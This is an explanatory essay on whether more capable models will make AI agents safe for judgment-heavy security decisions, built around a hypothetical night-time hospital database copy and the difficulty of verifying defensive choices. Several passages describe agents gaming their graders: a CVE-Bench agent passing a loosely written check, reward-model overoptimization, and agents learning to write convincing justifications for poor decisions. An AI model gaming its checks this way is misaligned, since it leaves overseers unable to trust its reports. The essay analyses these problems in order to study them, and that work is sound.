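# Will better models make AI agents safe in security work that depends on judgment?

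## The dispute and the security decisions it concerns

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Through the tools, one line of that text can start a search of a company's login records, and another can disable a user's account. The result of each step goes back into the model before it produces the next. Companies and public bodies now use such agents for part of the work of defending computer networks, including decisions in which a mistake can do serious harm and the evidence is limited. Security specialists disagree about whether better models will make agents safe in that role. Some expect errors to fall to a level that no longer matters, while others think that part of the error comes from the task itself and will remain however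 good the models become.

### What security teams do

Most large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers and networks around the clock. The team spends much of its time sorting alerts. Monitoring software raises an alert when it detects something unusual, such as a login from a new country, and an analyst decides which alerts deserve a closer look. Very few alerts do. Epp gives an example in *Winning the AI Cyber Race* of a million events a day, of which one in 100,000 is malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce about ten correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Teams fall behind. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC, but trust is still lacking*, reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only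 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert.

When an alert looks serious, analysts investigate it, using log files to work out what happened and who did it. As Epp points out, hypotheses come easily at this stage, but confirming one means assembling a timeline from millions of log entries. If the analysts conclude that an intruder is inside, they contain the intrusion by cutting a machine off from the network or disabling an account so that the intruder gets no further. They are under pressure to do this quickly. In early December 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

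Other security work continues even when no one is attacking. Teams look for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could exploit, rank them by urgency and install patches. With AI, finding vulnerabilities now takes much less work than ranking or patching them. Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners used its Mythos model to search widely used software and reported more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. Of 530 issues reported for repair, 75 had patches when Anthropic reviewed progress. Someone also has to judge whether a system or a supplier's product is safe enough to use. Epp calls "secure enough" subjective and says the assessments rely on noisy data that suppliers report about themselves.

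Security practitioners trust AI with some of these decisions more than others. SANS (2026), a training organisation for security staff, surveyed 536 of them, and *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports the results. When asked where they had confidence in AI decisions without human review, 49% chose classifying threats, 40% chose ranking vulnerabilities, and 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. Bromiley interprets this as a split between structured sorting, where AI tends to do well, and judgments that are new or depend on context. The figures measure respondents' confidence, which may be too high or too low.

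In the same survey, published in July 2026, 39% of respondents said they used AI for automated incident response, but only 7% of those with AI in service called it fully autonomous. Figures from the autumn differ on how widely AI is used. In the Dropzone survey, 39% used AI for autonomous investigations, whereas research by the intelligence firm Flashpoint found that only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI, according to Palmer (2026) in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*.

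### A database copied at 2 a.m.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. an administrator's account starts copying a hospital's patient database to a machine outside the building. The password was correct, and the account has permission to read the data. A thief with a stolen password would leave exactly these traces. So would an administrator moving the records to a new system, which hospitals prefer to do at night, when fewer people need the database.

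An AI agent monitoring the network can isolate the server by cutting its connections to everything else. That would stop a thief, but it may also halt the hospital's work, since doctors and nurses on the night shift could no longer open patient records. The agent can instead wait, which does no harm if the migration is real but lets a thief take every patient's records if it is not. It could also try to telephone the administrator, though the copying would continue in the meantime.

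Companies face similar decisions. Donoso (2026), in *The AI Efficacy Asymmetry Problem*, asks what happens if an agent misreads an alert and isolates a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a whole network, or disables an account the business depends on. He argues that an attacker whose agent succeeds 80% of the time is doing well, because a failed attempt uses only some computing and the agent can try again, while a defender is in trouble if an agent with the power to shut things down is wrong 20% of the time.

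The choice between isolating the server and waiting is a high-impact decision, meaning one in which errors are very damaging or irreversible. The hospital cannot undo a theft of records, and a doctor who cannot see a patient's allergies may seriously harm the patient. The situation is also an ambiguous case, because the evidence fits several explanations that require different actions.

Deciding well in that situation is also a judgment-heavy task, meaning that no easy, agreed test shows whether it was done well. Even the administrator's explanation the next morning may not settle the question. Suppose the agent isolated the server and the copying turned out to be a migration. The head of surgery, who had to postpone an operation, will call that a bad decision. The head of security may answer that it was the right one on the evidence available at 2 a.m., and that she would want the same again.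 They disagree about the decision even though they agree on every fact of the night.

Each of these properties can occur without the others, and none of them is the same as difficulty. A mathematical problem can go unsolved for decades without being ambiguous, because a computer can check whether each step of a proposed proof follows. A film recommendation is ambiguous, since what someone enjoyed last month fits several guesses about what they want tonight, but a poor guess wastes only one evening. Erasing a retired disk is high-impact because the data cannot be recovered, but anyone can check the serial number to see which disk to erase and whether the technician erased the right one. Marking the style of a school essay is judgment-heavy, although the marker has the whole essay to read and the mark has minor consequences.

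A decision can also be ambiguous beforehand but easy to test afterward. A crash report may describe a dangerous flaw or a harmless fault, and an engineer can try to exploit the flaw on a test copy of the software. This test is a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a result is correct. Montenegro notes that a working exploit proves the software vulnerable, but a failed one does not prove it safe.

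### The capability view and the structural view

The capability view is that better models will remove most of the danger in these tasks. Its defenders can argue that most serious mistakes by current agents are failures of ability, such as overlooking a log entry or inventing a fact, and that better models make fewer of them. They can add that a better agent will recognise sooner that it lacks evidence and get it, and that to be worth using, it only has to make better decisions than the tired analyst who would otherwise decide.

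Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, come nearest to stating this view. They call agentic AI "a potential general solution to security challenges" and list five abilities that they say current agents have to varying degrees and that are improving as the technology matures. Two are directly relevant to the hospital. Agents can process a large amount of material quickly enough to act within a tight time limit, and they can examine the thousandth case as carefully as the first. The paper's 16 applications include detecting insider threats, meaning misuse of a system by people with legitimate access. But most of its argument concerns labour, speed and scarce expertise. This gives good reason to expect that agents will examine far more alerts than people can, but less reason to expect that they will choose correctly when the evidence fits two explanations. Ciocarlie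 and colleagues also attach the condition that agents with security-critical tasks must themselves be secure.

Donoso's diagnosis also fits the capability view, because he attributes the danger to hallucination, the tendency of language models to confidently state falsehoods. If that is the main cause, a model that hallucinates less is safer. But he does not predict that the problem will go away, and he describes it as inherent in how the models were built and trained.

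The structural view is that part of the danger comes from the task and remains however good the model is. When a theft and a migration leave the same traces, a person or machine with only those traces will sometimes choose wrongly. If the hospital has never decided how much disruption it would accept to protect its records, there is not yet a right answer for a better model to find.

Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, makes the clearest published case for a view of this kind. He writes that AI has become better at attacking systems than at defending them. This is not much disputed, and Joshua Saxe, who worked on language models and security at Meta, also wrote in March 2026 that defensive tools were lagging behind. Montenegro rejects the "conventional read" that defence will catch up as models improve. Developers train models by letting them attempt a task many thousands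 of times and rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic check. Attacks are easy to check this way because an exploit either runs or fails. Defence has no check as quick and simple, because confirming that an alert is real or that a system is now safe takes wide knowledge of the surroundings and often a long wait. Montenegro therefore argues that the gap is "not a maturity lag", and he expects more capable models to widen it about as often as they narrow it.

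This argument is about how models learn, which is a separate issue from the hospital's evidence. A model with excellent training in defence might still face traces that fit two readings, and a model with little specific training might reason its way to a good decision where the evidence allows one. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) is closer to the hospital's difficulty. It argues that AI has to compress reality into a form that a model can process, and that models lack local contextual knowledge, which in the hospital would include the migration due that week.

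### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that the danger is structural may mean either of two things. The weak claim is that some error remains unless somebody adds information. In the hospital, that information could be an entry in the maintenance calendar, an answer from the administrator, or a decision by management about what matters more. This claim is hard to deny, and a defender of the capability view can accept it and still argue that a good agent will collect most of the missing information by itself. The two sides then disagree about how often the information exists and arrives in time, and about how high the error floor is. The error floor is the lowest average loss that any decision-maker can reach with the available information.

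The strong claim is that no model can learn certain evaluation functions from language. An evaluation function is whatever ranks possible decisions from better to worse, whether a written rule, a measurement or an expert's judgment. The hospital's head of security may rank her options very well but be unable to explain how, which is the mark of tacit knowledge. If the strong claim is true of her ranking, an agent could not learn it from any amount of text, and neither a longer manual nor a larger model would help.

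Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, written for the Australian Army, comes closest to this. Freestone argues that ordinary language is often ambiguous and depends on context, so systems that take instructions in it remain "unsuited to high-stakes tasks" even if they become as reliable as communication between people. Soldiers also take orders in ordinary language, and armies trust them with very high stakes. Freestone explains this by pointing to the shared training and background that supply much of what the words leave out, but a model might or might not be able to acquire enough of that background. The argument also concerns giving commands, which is a separate matter from whether a model can learn to rank decisions.

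The other writers qualify their claims too. Montenegro makes an exception for "a different kind of model, not a bigger one", such as a system that reasons about how a network behaves and checks its own conclusions. The Schneier on Security essay warns that prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in material that a model reads, might be unsolvable, but it limits that warning to "today's LLMs" (large language models).

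Epp thinks defenders can build many of the verifiers they lack, for instance by planting fake passwords that nobody has an honest reason to use. Such decoys would help the hospital only in some cases. A thief might try a planted password, but a fake patient record in the database would be copied in both a theft and a migration, so it wouldn't help distinguish them. One reader of Epp's essay asked which parts of such work remain "irreducibly judgmental" and left the question open.

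No author seems to defend the strong claim without qualification. It is best treated as the most extreme form the structural view could take. Evidence for the weak claim does not by itself support the strong one.

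## How models learn what counts as a good decision

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of books, web pages and code. The collection contains a great deal about security, including many people's opinions about good and bad decisions. Developers then train the model further by letting it act and scoring what it does. An evaluation function produces the scores, so this is when an agent might learn a ranking like that of the hospital's head of security, even if she has never put it into words.

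### Training against a score

The simplest evaluation function to train with is a verifier, because it has only two grades, pass and fail. Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at breaking into web servers, which security firms do to find weaknesses before criminals find them. The developer sets up a copy of a server with a known flaw, puts a secret file on it, and asks the model for the file's contents. The model tries one command after another. When it stops, a short program compares its answer with the file and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

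Say the model makes eight attempts to break into the same server and two succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts that average from each score, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the commands in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. After many thousands of rounds on different servers, the model can become much better at break-ins without anyone explaining how to do one. But if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that server.

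Training rewards a model only for what the score measures. If the check is only whether the model read a file, the model gets a 1 even if it crashed the server first. A developer who cares about the crash has to add it to the check. Keles, a writer on software verification, asks whether two people would ever write the same tests for the same system. They probably wouldn't, so even an automatic check depends on somebody's judgment about what matters.

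METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent 18 programming tasks from two open-source projects and scored the work using both the projects' own tests and human review (*Research Update*, 2025). Code that passed the tests often still needed repairs before anyone could use it. The model dates from early 2025, and newer ones write better code, but a model at any level of ability can pass a test without doing the job well.

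### Wei's claim about verification

Jason Wei, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He calls a task verifiable if it has five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a computer can check a solution within seconds, it can check many at the same time, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Most benchmarks lack this ranking, but Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail scores over many examples serves the same purpose.

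Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can take many small steps with a lot of information in each. As evidence, he notes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as he also says, a benchmark without a quick and agreed check would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have few measurements of progress on tasks that are hard to check, and could have missed some of that progress.

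Breaking into the test server has every property on Wei's list, but the hospital's choice at 2 a.m. has almost none of them. The heads of surgery and security disagree about what a good decision would be, they learn the facts the next morning if at all, and nobody can repeat the same night a thousand times. The outcome is also a poor guide to the quality of the decision, since a sensible decision can turn out badly.

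Models may still learn to make such choices. Wei's law is about how easily developers can train a model for a task, and a model may carry over what it learned on other tasks. Developers can also make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. For example, an answer key makes it trivial to mark a maths problem that would otherwise be hard to mark. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim therefore distinguishes checking the actual problem someone wants solved from training on related problems whose answers the developer already knows.

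A developer could use this for the hospital by building a copy of its network and staging a few thousand thefts and migrations there. The developer would know which were thefts and could score an agent's guesses instantly. There would still be no verifier on the real night, but the agent would have had a lot of relevant practice. Staging can't supply the penalty for cutting off the server during a genuine migration, so somebody has to choose it, and that choice determines how cautious the agent becomes.

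### Why defenders get fewer answers

Epp's essay applies Wei's law to security. Like Montenegro, Epp contrasts the attacker, who gets an immediate yes or no, with the defender, who often never learns whether an alert was real.

The detector in his example watches a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and on average raises 9.9 real alarms and 9,999.9 false ones. The precision, meaning the share of alarms that are real, is therefore

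9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%.

(Epp rounds down to 9 real alarms and 0.09%.) Catching every attack would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. For half to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

Epp concludes that training a model on this signal produces garbage. That is right if the developer treats every alert as an attack. If analysts investigated every alert and recorded what they found, the records would be good training material, although they would contain only about ten attacks a day. But the Dropzone survey found that analysts leave many alerts uninvestigated, and an agent that wrongly closes one of those may never be penalized for it. Attacks that raise no alert are even harder to count. For this reason, bfilar's *Evaluating LLM-Generated Detection Rules* scores AI-written rules for catching malicious email without estimating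 how many malicious emails they miss.

Even with complete records, the developer would have to decide how heavily to penalise different mistakes. An agent that dismissed all 10,000 or so alarms would be right 99.9% of the time, so scoring it on accuracy alone would reward it for doing nothing. The usual remedy is to penalise a missed attack more than a needless investigation. If the penalty is 1,000 times as large, dismissing every alarm and investigating every alarm score about the same, because there are about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Investigating every alarm scores better than dismissing them all if the ratio is higher, and worse if it is lower. The developer can't get the right ratio from the security logs, because it depends on what the organisation stands to lose and how much interruption it will accept.

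Besides planted passwords, Epp wants defenders to build verifiers such as replays of recorded attacks, which test whether a detection rule fires, and policies that a computer can check. The hospital might adopt a rule that nobody copies the patient database without an approved request. A program could then check immediately whether an agent had enforced the rule. But it would check only whether a request was on file, not whether the copying was theft, and the rule would stop a legitimate migration if somebody forgot the paperwork. One reader of the essay, who signs himself Matthias, warned that people stop seeing a verifier's blind spots once they take its approval as proof.

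### Sec-Gemini and Project Ire

Epp compares two AI agents to show how much verifiers matter. He puts precision at about 12% for Google's Sec-Gemini, which reconstructs attacks from log files, and at 98% for Microsoft's Project Ire, which decides whether software is malicious. He says the underlying models are of the same calibre and concludes that the difference comes from the verifier.

The 98% is correct for one test. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, published in August 2025, the agent examined a public collection of Windows drivers, the small programs that connect an operating system to hardware. Of the files it flagged as malware, 98% were malicious (its precision), and it caught 83% of all the malicious files (its recall). Epp leaves out a harder test on nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify. Precision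 in that test was still 89%, but the agent caught only 26% of the malicious files.

Epp gives no source for the 12%. The abstract of Google's own talk, *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting* (Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer, 2025), reports "high recall and precision" on 100 real compromised systems but gives no figures for either.

Even if the 12% is accurate, it isn't directly comparable to Project Ire's 98%, because the agents did different jobs. Project Ire gives one verdict on one file, while Sec-Gemini has to pick out the individual records that belong to an attack, in investigations that can involve hundreds of millions of them. Precision depends heavily on how rare the target is. Microsoft's figures imply that just over half the drivers in its test were malicious, and Project Ire reached 98% precision while wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. With the same error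 rates on Epp's million daily events, it would raise about 8 real alarms and 20,000 false ones, for a precision of 0.04%. If malicious records are as rare as in Epp's example, 12% would be an excellent result.

Project Ire also probably lacks the kind of verifier that Epp credits it with. Microsoft writes that malware classification "lacks a computable validator" and that the AI must make judgment calls which only expert review can confirm. Epp says almost the same of Sec-Gemini. Project Ire does have a tool that compares the claims in its report with the evidence it collected and with statements from human experts. In one case the agent suggested that a function was there to hinder analysis, and the tool marked the claim as unsupported. This is a useful check on the argument, but the verdict can be wrong even when every claim is supported. Project Ire is therefore weak evidence about the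 effect of a true verifier. It is better evidence that an agent can do useful work on a judgment-heavy task without one, and its recall on the hard files indicates how well an agent could do this in 2025.

### When the experts' answers are wrong

When there is no mechanical check, an expert's verdict is the obvious substitute, though experts make mistakes. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, said in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that in several cases the agent had contradicted a human expert and turned out to be right. Training that scored the agent against the expert's label would have penalised it for those answers.

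Saxe (2026), in *The Hard Part Isn't Building the Agent*, makes this argument more generally. According to a summary of the talk, which he gave in March 2026 while at Meta, precision and recall fail in security because the labels behind them are unreliable. An AI-written review published with the summary puts the share of wrong labels at 1 to 3%. Real attacks are so rare that even this few errors can outnumber them. Suppose analysts check all of Epp's 10,000 false alarms and mistakenly record 1% of them as attacks. Their records then show 110 attacks, of which 10 are real. Measured against those records, an agent that flags only the 10 real attacks has a recall of 9%, while an agent that also repeats all the analysts' mistakes has a recall of 100%.

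Saxe proposes assessing an agent as one would a human security engineer, by the quality of its reasoning. The agenda of the *[un]prompted Conference*, where he spoke, also lists evidence gathering and tool use among the things he would grade. In the hospital case, an assessor could ask whether the agent looked at the maintenance calendar, whether it tried to reach the administrator, and whether it claimed more than the logs supported. The assessor can answer these questions without knowing whether the copying was a theft, so luck doesn't affect the grade. The head of security defended her decision in a similar way the next morning. However, the assessor still needs a standard for good reasoning, and an agent may learn to write convincing explanations of poor decisions.

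Wrong labels don't necessarily prevent a model from learning. Saxe's earlier slides, *The dam on AI security automation will break*, cite ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that made modern image recognition possible. About 6% of the labels in its validation set were wrong. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when there are enough examples. Similarly, Mishler argues in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* that AI graders can often identify which of two agents is better on average, even when they are unreliable about any single answer. A noisy grader may therefore be good enough to help improve an agent but too unreliable to approve a single decision, such as isolating a server.

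Label noise does more harm in security than in photographs, for two reasons. ImageNet had plenty of correct examples of each kind of object, whereas in the calculation above, harmless events labeled as attacks outnumber real attacks ten to one. Analysts also share habits, so if all of them treat large transfers at night as theft, collecting more labels will only repeat the error.

### The capability argument in premises

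Saxe's slides are mostly optimistic. Coding agents improved quickly, he argues, because companies paid for good data and built environments in which models could practise, and security can do the same. He puts the difference that practice environments made on a mathematics contest at 85% against 20%. A defender of the capability view can turn this into an argument against the strong claim that no model can learn certain evaluation functions:

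- Models learn from outcomes, from experts' preferences and from graded rubrics, as well as from text.
- People can collect these signals for judgment-heavy tasks.
- A model can therefore learn the evaluation function for such a task even if nobody has written it down.

There is good evidence that models learn from all of these signals. Outcomes are what the break-in example used. To train on preferences, a developer shows an expert two records of an agent handling the same incident and asks which is better. She doesn't have to say why. After many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each record a score that predicts them. If two records have scores a and b, the standard formula for the chance that she prefers the first is

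1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores mean an even chance of being chosen, a one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a three-point lead means 95%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions match her choices as closely as possible, then trains the agent to get high scores from it. The reward model now serves as an evaluation function that nobody wrote by hand. Saxe's slides mention a commercial example, the coding tool Cursor, whose makers train its autocomplete partly on whether users accept or reject suggestions.

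Rubric training breaks the judgment into parts. For each practice case, a rubric lists what a good answer should contain and how much each item is worth. Another model marks the agent's answer item by item, and the weighted total is the reward. In the hospital, a rubric might give five points for checking the calendar before isolating the server and take five away for reporting a theft as confirmed when it wasn't. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way on medical and science questions, with rubrics that language models had drafted from reference answers. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained on a single overall mark from an AI grader. This is encouraging for a field where answers are rarely just right or wrong, but HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics, written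 by doctors. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to satisfy written criteria, and is weaker evidence about qualities the doctors left out.

Rubrics also require an expert to write down her criteria. They are easier to write than a general rule because she only has to say what matters in one case at a time. Still, the conclusion that models can learn an unwritten evaluation function rests mainly on evidence from preferences and outcomes.

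#### Collecting the signals

People can collect such signals for security decisions when the cases are clear. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) staged attacks on their own machines and recorded what they did, so they knew the right answers. For the task of telling real attacks from false alarms, they chose techniques that clearly indicated a compromise, because they wanted accurate labels that a computer could score. This is sensible for a test, but a developer who chose training cases the same way would leave out most of the ambiguous ones.

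Preferences are useful here mainly because experts can compare two responses to an ambiguous case even when nobody knows what happened. Collecting these comparisons is expensive, since each one may require reading an hour-long investigation, and companies rarely share their incident records. Saxe regards practice environments as a partial answer because they need far less expert data. A determined company or government could overcome many of these problems of money and access.

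Disagreement between experts is harder to overcome. Suppose 60% of the hospital's senior staff would isolate the server and 40% would wait. Under the formula above, the reward model will score isolation only about 0.4 points higher. An agent trained hard to maximize that score will then isolate the server nearly every time, turning a narrow majority of the people asked into a fixed policy. If the developer had asked more surgeons and fewer security staff, the agent might have learned to wait. The agent has learned an evaluation function, but the developer, by choosing whom to ask, decided a question that the hospital had not settled.

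#### When the agent exploits its grader

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the learned ranking stays close to the experts' own ranking after the agent has been trained to score as highly as possible. A reward model is an approximation built from a limited number of expert choices. If it slightly overvalues long, confident reports, for instance, training will push the agent to write longer and more confident reports, which the experts may never have seen when they made their choices.

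Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of a human and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its choices. They then trained language models to score well with the proxies. The scores from the proxies kept climbing, but the score from the large model rose at first and later fell. With reinforcement learning, the score from the large model followed the formula d(α − β log d), where d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. Larger proxies and more data improved the results but didn't remove the decline.

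Automatic verifiers have the same weakness. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications, and one of its tasks is to make an application contact a forbidden server. The original check only looked at whether something had contacted that server, which doesn't prove that the application did. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that an agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, kept passing a version of the task that should have been difficult for it. The designers have since tightened the check.

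That repair is also the main reply to the objection. Developers can look at what a trained agent does, ask experts to judge its newest behaviour, and retrain the grader on their answers. They can also stop training before the decline begins, or combine several graders in the hope that they make different mistakes. Progress in AI may improve the grader as well as the agent, since a more capable model may also be better at grading. These methods don't require a perfect grader, but somebody must notice when its scores no longer match the real quality of the decisions.

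Gao and colleagues could easily notice the problem in their experiment because they could consult the large reward model at any time. The hospital would have to rely on its head of security, who would read a sample of the agent's decisions each month and judge them without seeing the grader's score. She can apply unwritten standards as well as written ones, as long as she can recognise a bad decision when she reads about it. She would miss a mistake that looks like good work to both her and the grader, such as a thorough, well-argued report that leaves out the one log entry she needed to judge it.

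## Expert skill that is hard to put into words

The hospital's head of security is using tacit knowledge when she recognises a bad decision but cannot fully say what makes it bad. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". If her standards are tacit, they will be missing from any manual she writes, and a model trained only on manuals would not learn them.

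### Polanyi's argument

Two of Polanyi's examples are riding a bicycle and recognising a face. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing how, and some have a completely wrong idea of how they do it. Any description of a friend would fit millions of other people, yet we can pick the friend out at a glance.

Polanyi (1962) explains both cases in *Tacit Knowing* by distinguishing attending to something from relying on it. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the whole face and relies on its details, such as the spacing of the eyes, without attending to them. People can describe what they attend to but are often unsure or ignorant of what they only rely on. Examining the details one by one only partly solves the problem, because a detail means less outside the whole. Polanyi counts medical diagnosis among these skills. A student can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook but has to learn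 to recognise them at the bedside, with a teacher. A security analyst who glances at a night's logins and feels that one is wrong may be doing something similar.

Polanyi accepts that scientists can sometimes discover how a skill works, but points out that people could ride bicycles before anyone had studied how. He also argues that when people teach a skill, their instructions always leave a gap that pupils have to close by their own effort. Pupils who succeed discover tacit knowledge that the teacher could not tell them. Polanyi's argument leaves open whether a model with enough examples or practice could close the same gap.

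Three claims about an expert's rule are easy to confuse here:

- The expert cannot state the rule.
- Nobody could state it, because it has no statement that a person could follow.
- Nobody could learn it from records of the expert's decisions, and neither could a model.

An expert's inability to state a rule is weak evidence that a model cannot learn it. People cannot say how they recognise a face, and there may be no usable description of how they do it, but software learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs. A rule can also be easy to state but impossible to learn from records. The head of security might have a rule never to isolate a server during surgery, but nobody could discover it from security logs that leave out the operating schedule. Polanyi's examples mainly support the claim that experts cannot state their rules. The strong structural claim, that no model can learn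 certain evaluation functions from language, is true only if the rule is also absent from anything that others could write down, including records of what the expert decided.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three kinds of knowledge. They usually occur together, but they create different problems for a machine.

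Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if they tried. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may keep it secret, or may not realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of scientists who tried to build a new kind of laser from circuit diagrams. They naturally put a heavy component on the bench, which made its connecting wire too long for the laser to work. Groups with a working laser mounted the component just above the electrode, and visitors could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered.

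Similarly, a security analyst might always check a server's time zone before comparing its log with another, and never mention this because it seems obvious. She could explain the habit in writing if somebody asked about it. A recording of her screen would also show it, and a new colleague at the next desk would soon pick it up.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. Security testers who pick locks to find out whether an intruder could enter a building work largely by feel. People can't get that feel from reading, although a recording of the movements and forces might be enough for a robot. Collins includes the limits of the human brain in this category and thinks they don't stop anyone from building the knowledge into machines, according to an abstract on Cardiff University's *Publications* page. An analyst may notice that the rhythm of a fast-scrolling log has changed but be unable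 to say how, while a program can measure the change if the log contains the time of each event.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. Collins's example is a martial artist who could win by hitting an opponent with a baseball bat. Everyone in the sport knows that this would not count, and its members collectively decide what does. In the hospital, nurses on a busy ward may log in with a colleague's account although the written policy forbids it. An experienced security officer knows when people tolerate this, when they would call it misconduct, and how attitudes changed after the last data leak. The policy can be learned from text, and past cases show where the limit used to be. Collins thinks that keeping up with changes in the limit requires participation, and that this kind of knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far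 as we can foresee", though he allows that somebody may one day find a way.

#### Can only participation convey it?

Collins and Thorne apply this idea to language models. For their main example, a survey, Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. The paper was by a physics professor and looked professional, but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, for instance, and the journal's authors and citations formed a closed circle. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mostly by talking in small groups of experts, and that language models have no access to those conversations. The same could be true of security, where teams discuss live attacks on calls and in private groups.

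However, a model could check many of the physicists' reasons against written records, such as the author's publications and the journal's citations. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text. They object that purely statistical criteria would also exclude radical new ideas, which physicists sometimes choose to consider. They also expect that models will be able to learn from speech, if they can't already, and worry about who would control which conversations the models learned from. So part of the problem is access to conversations. A hospital could give an agent transcripts of its security meetings, but the agent would still miss what people say in the corridor.

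Stephen Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, questions whether this tacit knowledge is collective. He argues that Collins's evidence concerns social interaction and doesn't establish that collective facts exist. If newcomers simply learn by interacting with other people, an AI agent that interacts with people in similar ways might learn the same things.

It can also be hard to tell whether a machine has learned a skill or people are making up for its shortcomings. Ribeiro and Collins baked bread with and without a home bread-making machine whose designers had supposedly captured a master baker's tacit knowledge. According to the abstract on Cardiff University's page, the machine imitated only a few of the baker's actions, and its success depended on what other people contributed. Similarly, a security agent could appear to understand a hospital's customs because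 the night engineer quietly reverses its worst decisions. If the hospital later removed the engineer to save money, it would discover how much the agent had not learned.

### A minute's instruction in chick sexing

Chick sexing is a well-known example of a skill that seems impossible to put into words. Egg producers want to separate females from males soon after hatching, when the two look almost identical. A professional opens the vent under the chick's tail and looks at a bump the size of a pinhead. Experts can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they say they often have no idea how they decide.

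For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They asked him to circle the important region in a set of photographs, and noticed that the bump there was convex in males and flat or concave in females. When they showed him a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it distinguished the sexes. They then wrote a one-page instruction sheet, with drawings, explaining where to look and what shape to look for.

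Thirty-six students and academics with no experience judged 18 photographs, half of them of males. They then judged the same photographs again in a different order, but half of these novices first spent about a minute reading the sheet. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% among those who read it and fell from 59% to 54% among those who did not. (The paper gives the number of uninstructed novices as 16, although half of 36 is 18.) The two groups came from different universities, so novices were not assigned to them at random, but a difference between universities is unlikely to explain so large a gain.

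Five professionals, with an average of 24 years' experience, scored 72% on the same photographs. Instruction also made the novices more likely to struggle with the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match.

The shared pattern of mistakes suggests that the professionals do use the shape of the bump, or something closely related to it. This evidence matters because the convexity rule could describe the chicks correctly but have little to do with how professionals judge them. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) criticises Collins for blurring this difference between a process in the world and somebody's knowledge of it. Physicists, for example, can explain how a bicycle stays upright without describing anything that a cyclist knows.

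The experiment does not show that a minute's reading can replace years of work. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and professionals normally handle live birds, whose bumps they can press to see the shape more clearly. Even after Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how common each type is, the professionals' expected accuracy was 84%, against 90% for the instructed novices. But nobody taught the novices how to hold a chick and open its vent. Professionals said they reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months but needed two to six years to reach their best, partly because they had to learn rare types in which the usual difference was hard to see. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of labelled pictures would speed up this learning.

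Chick sexers could not fully explain their skill, but other people could write down a rule that covered much of it. Part of the skill was relational, in Collins's sense, because nobody had asked the right questions and drawn the answer. The rare types may be too numerous for a short rule, but people might still learn them from labelled examples. Similarly, when a security analyst says "it just looked wrong", someone should try to find out what she saw.

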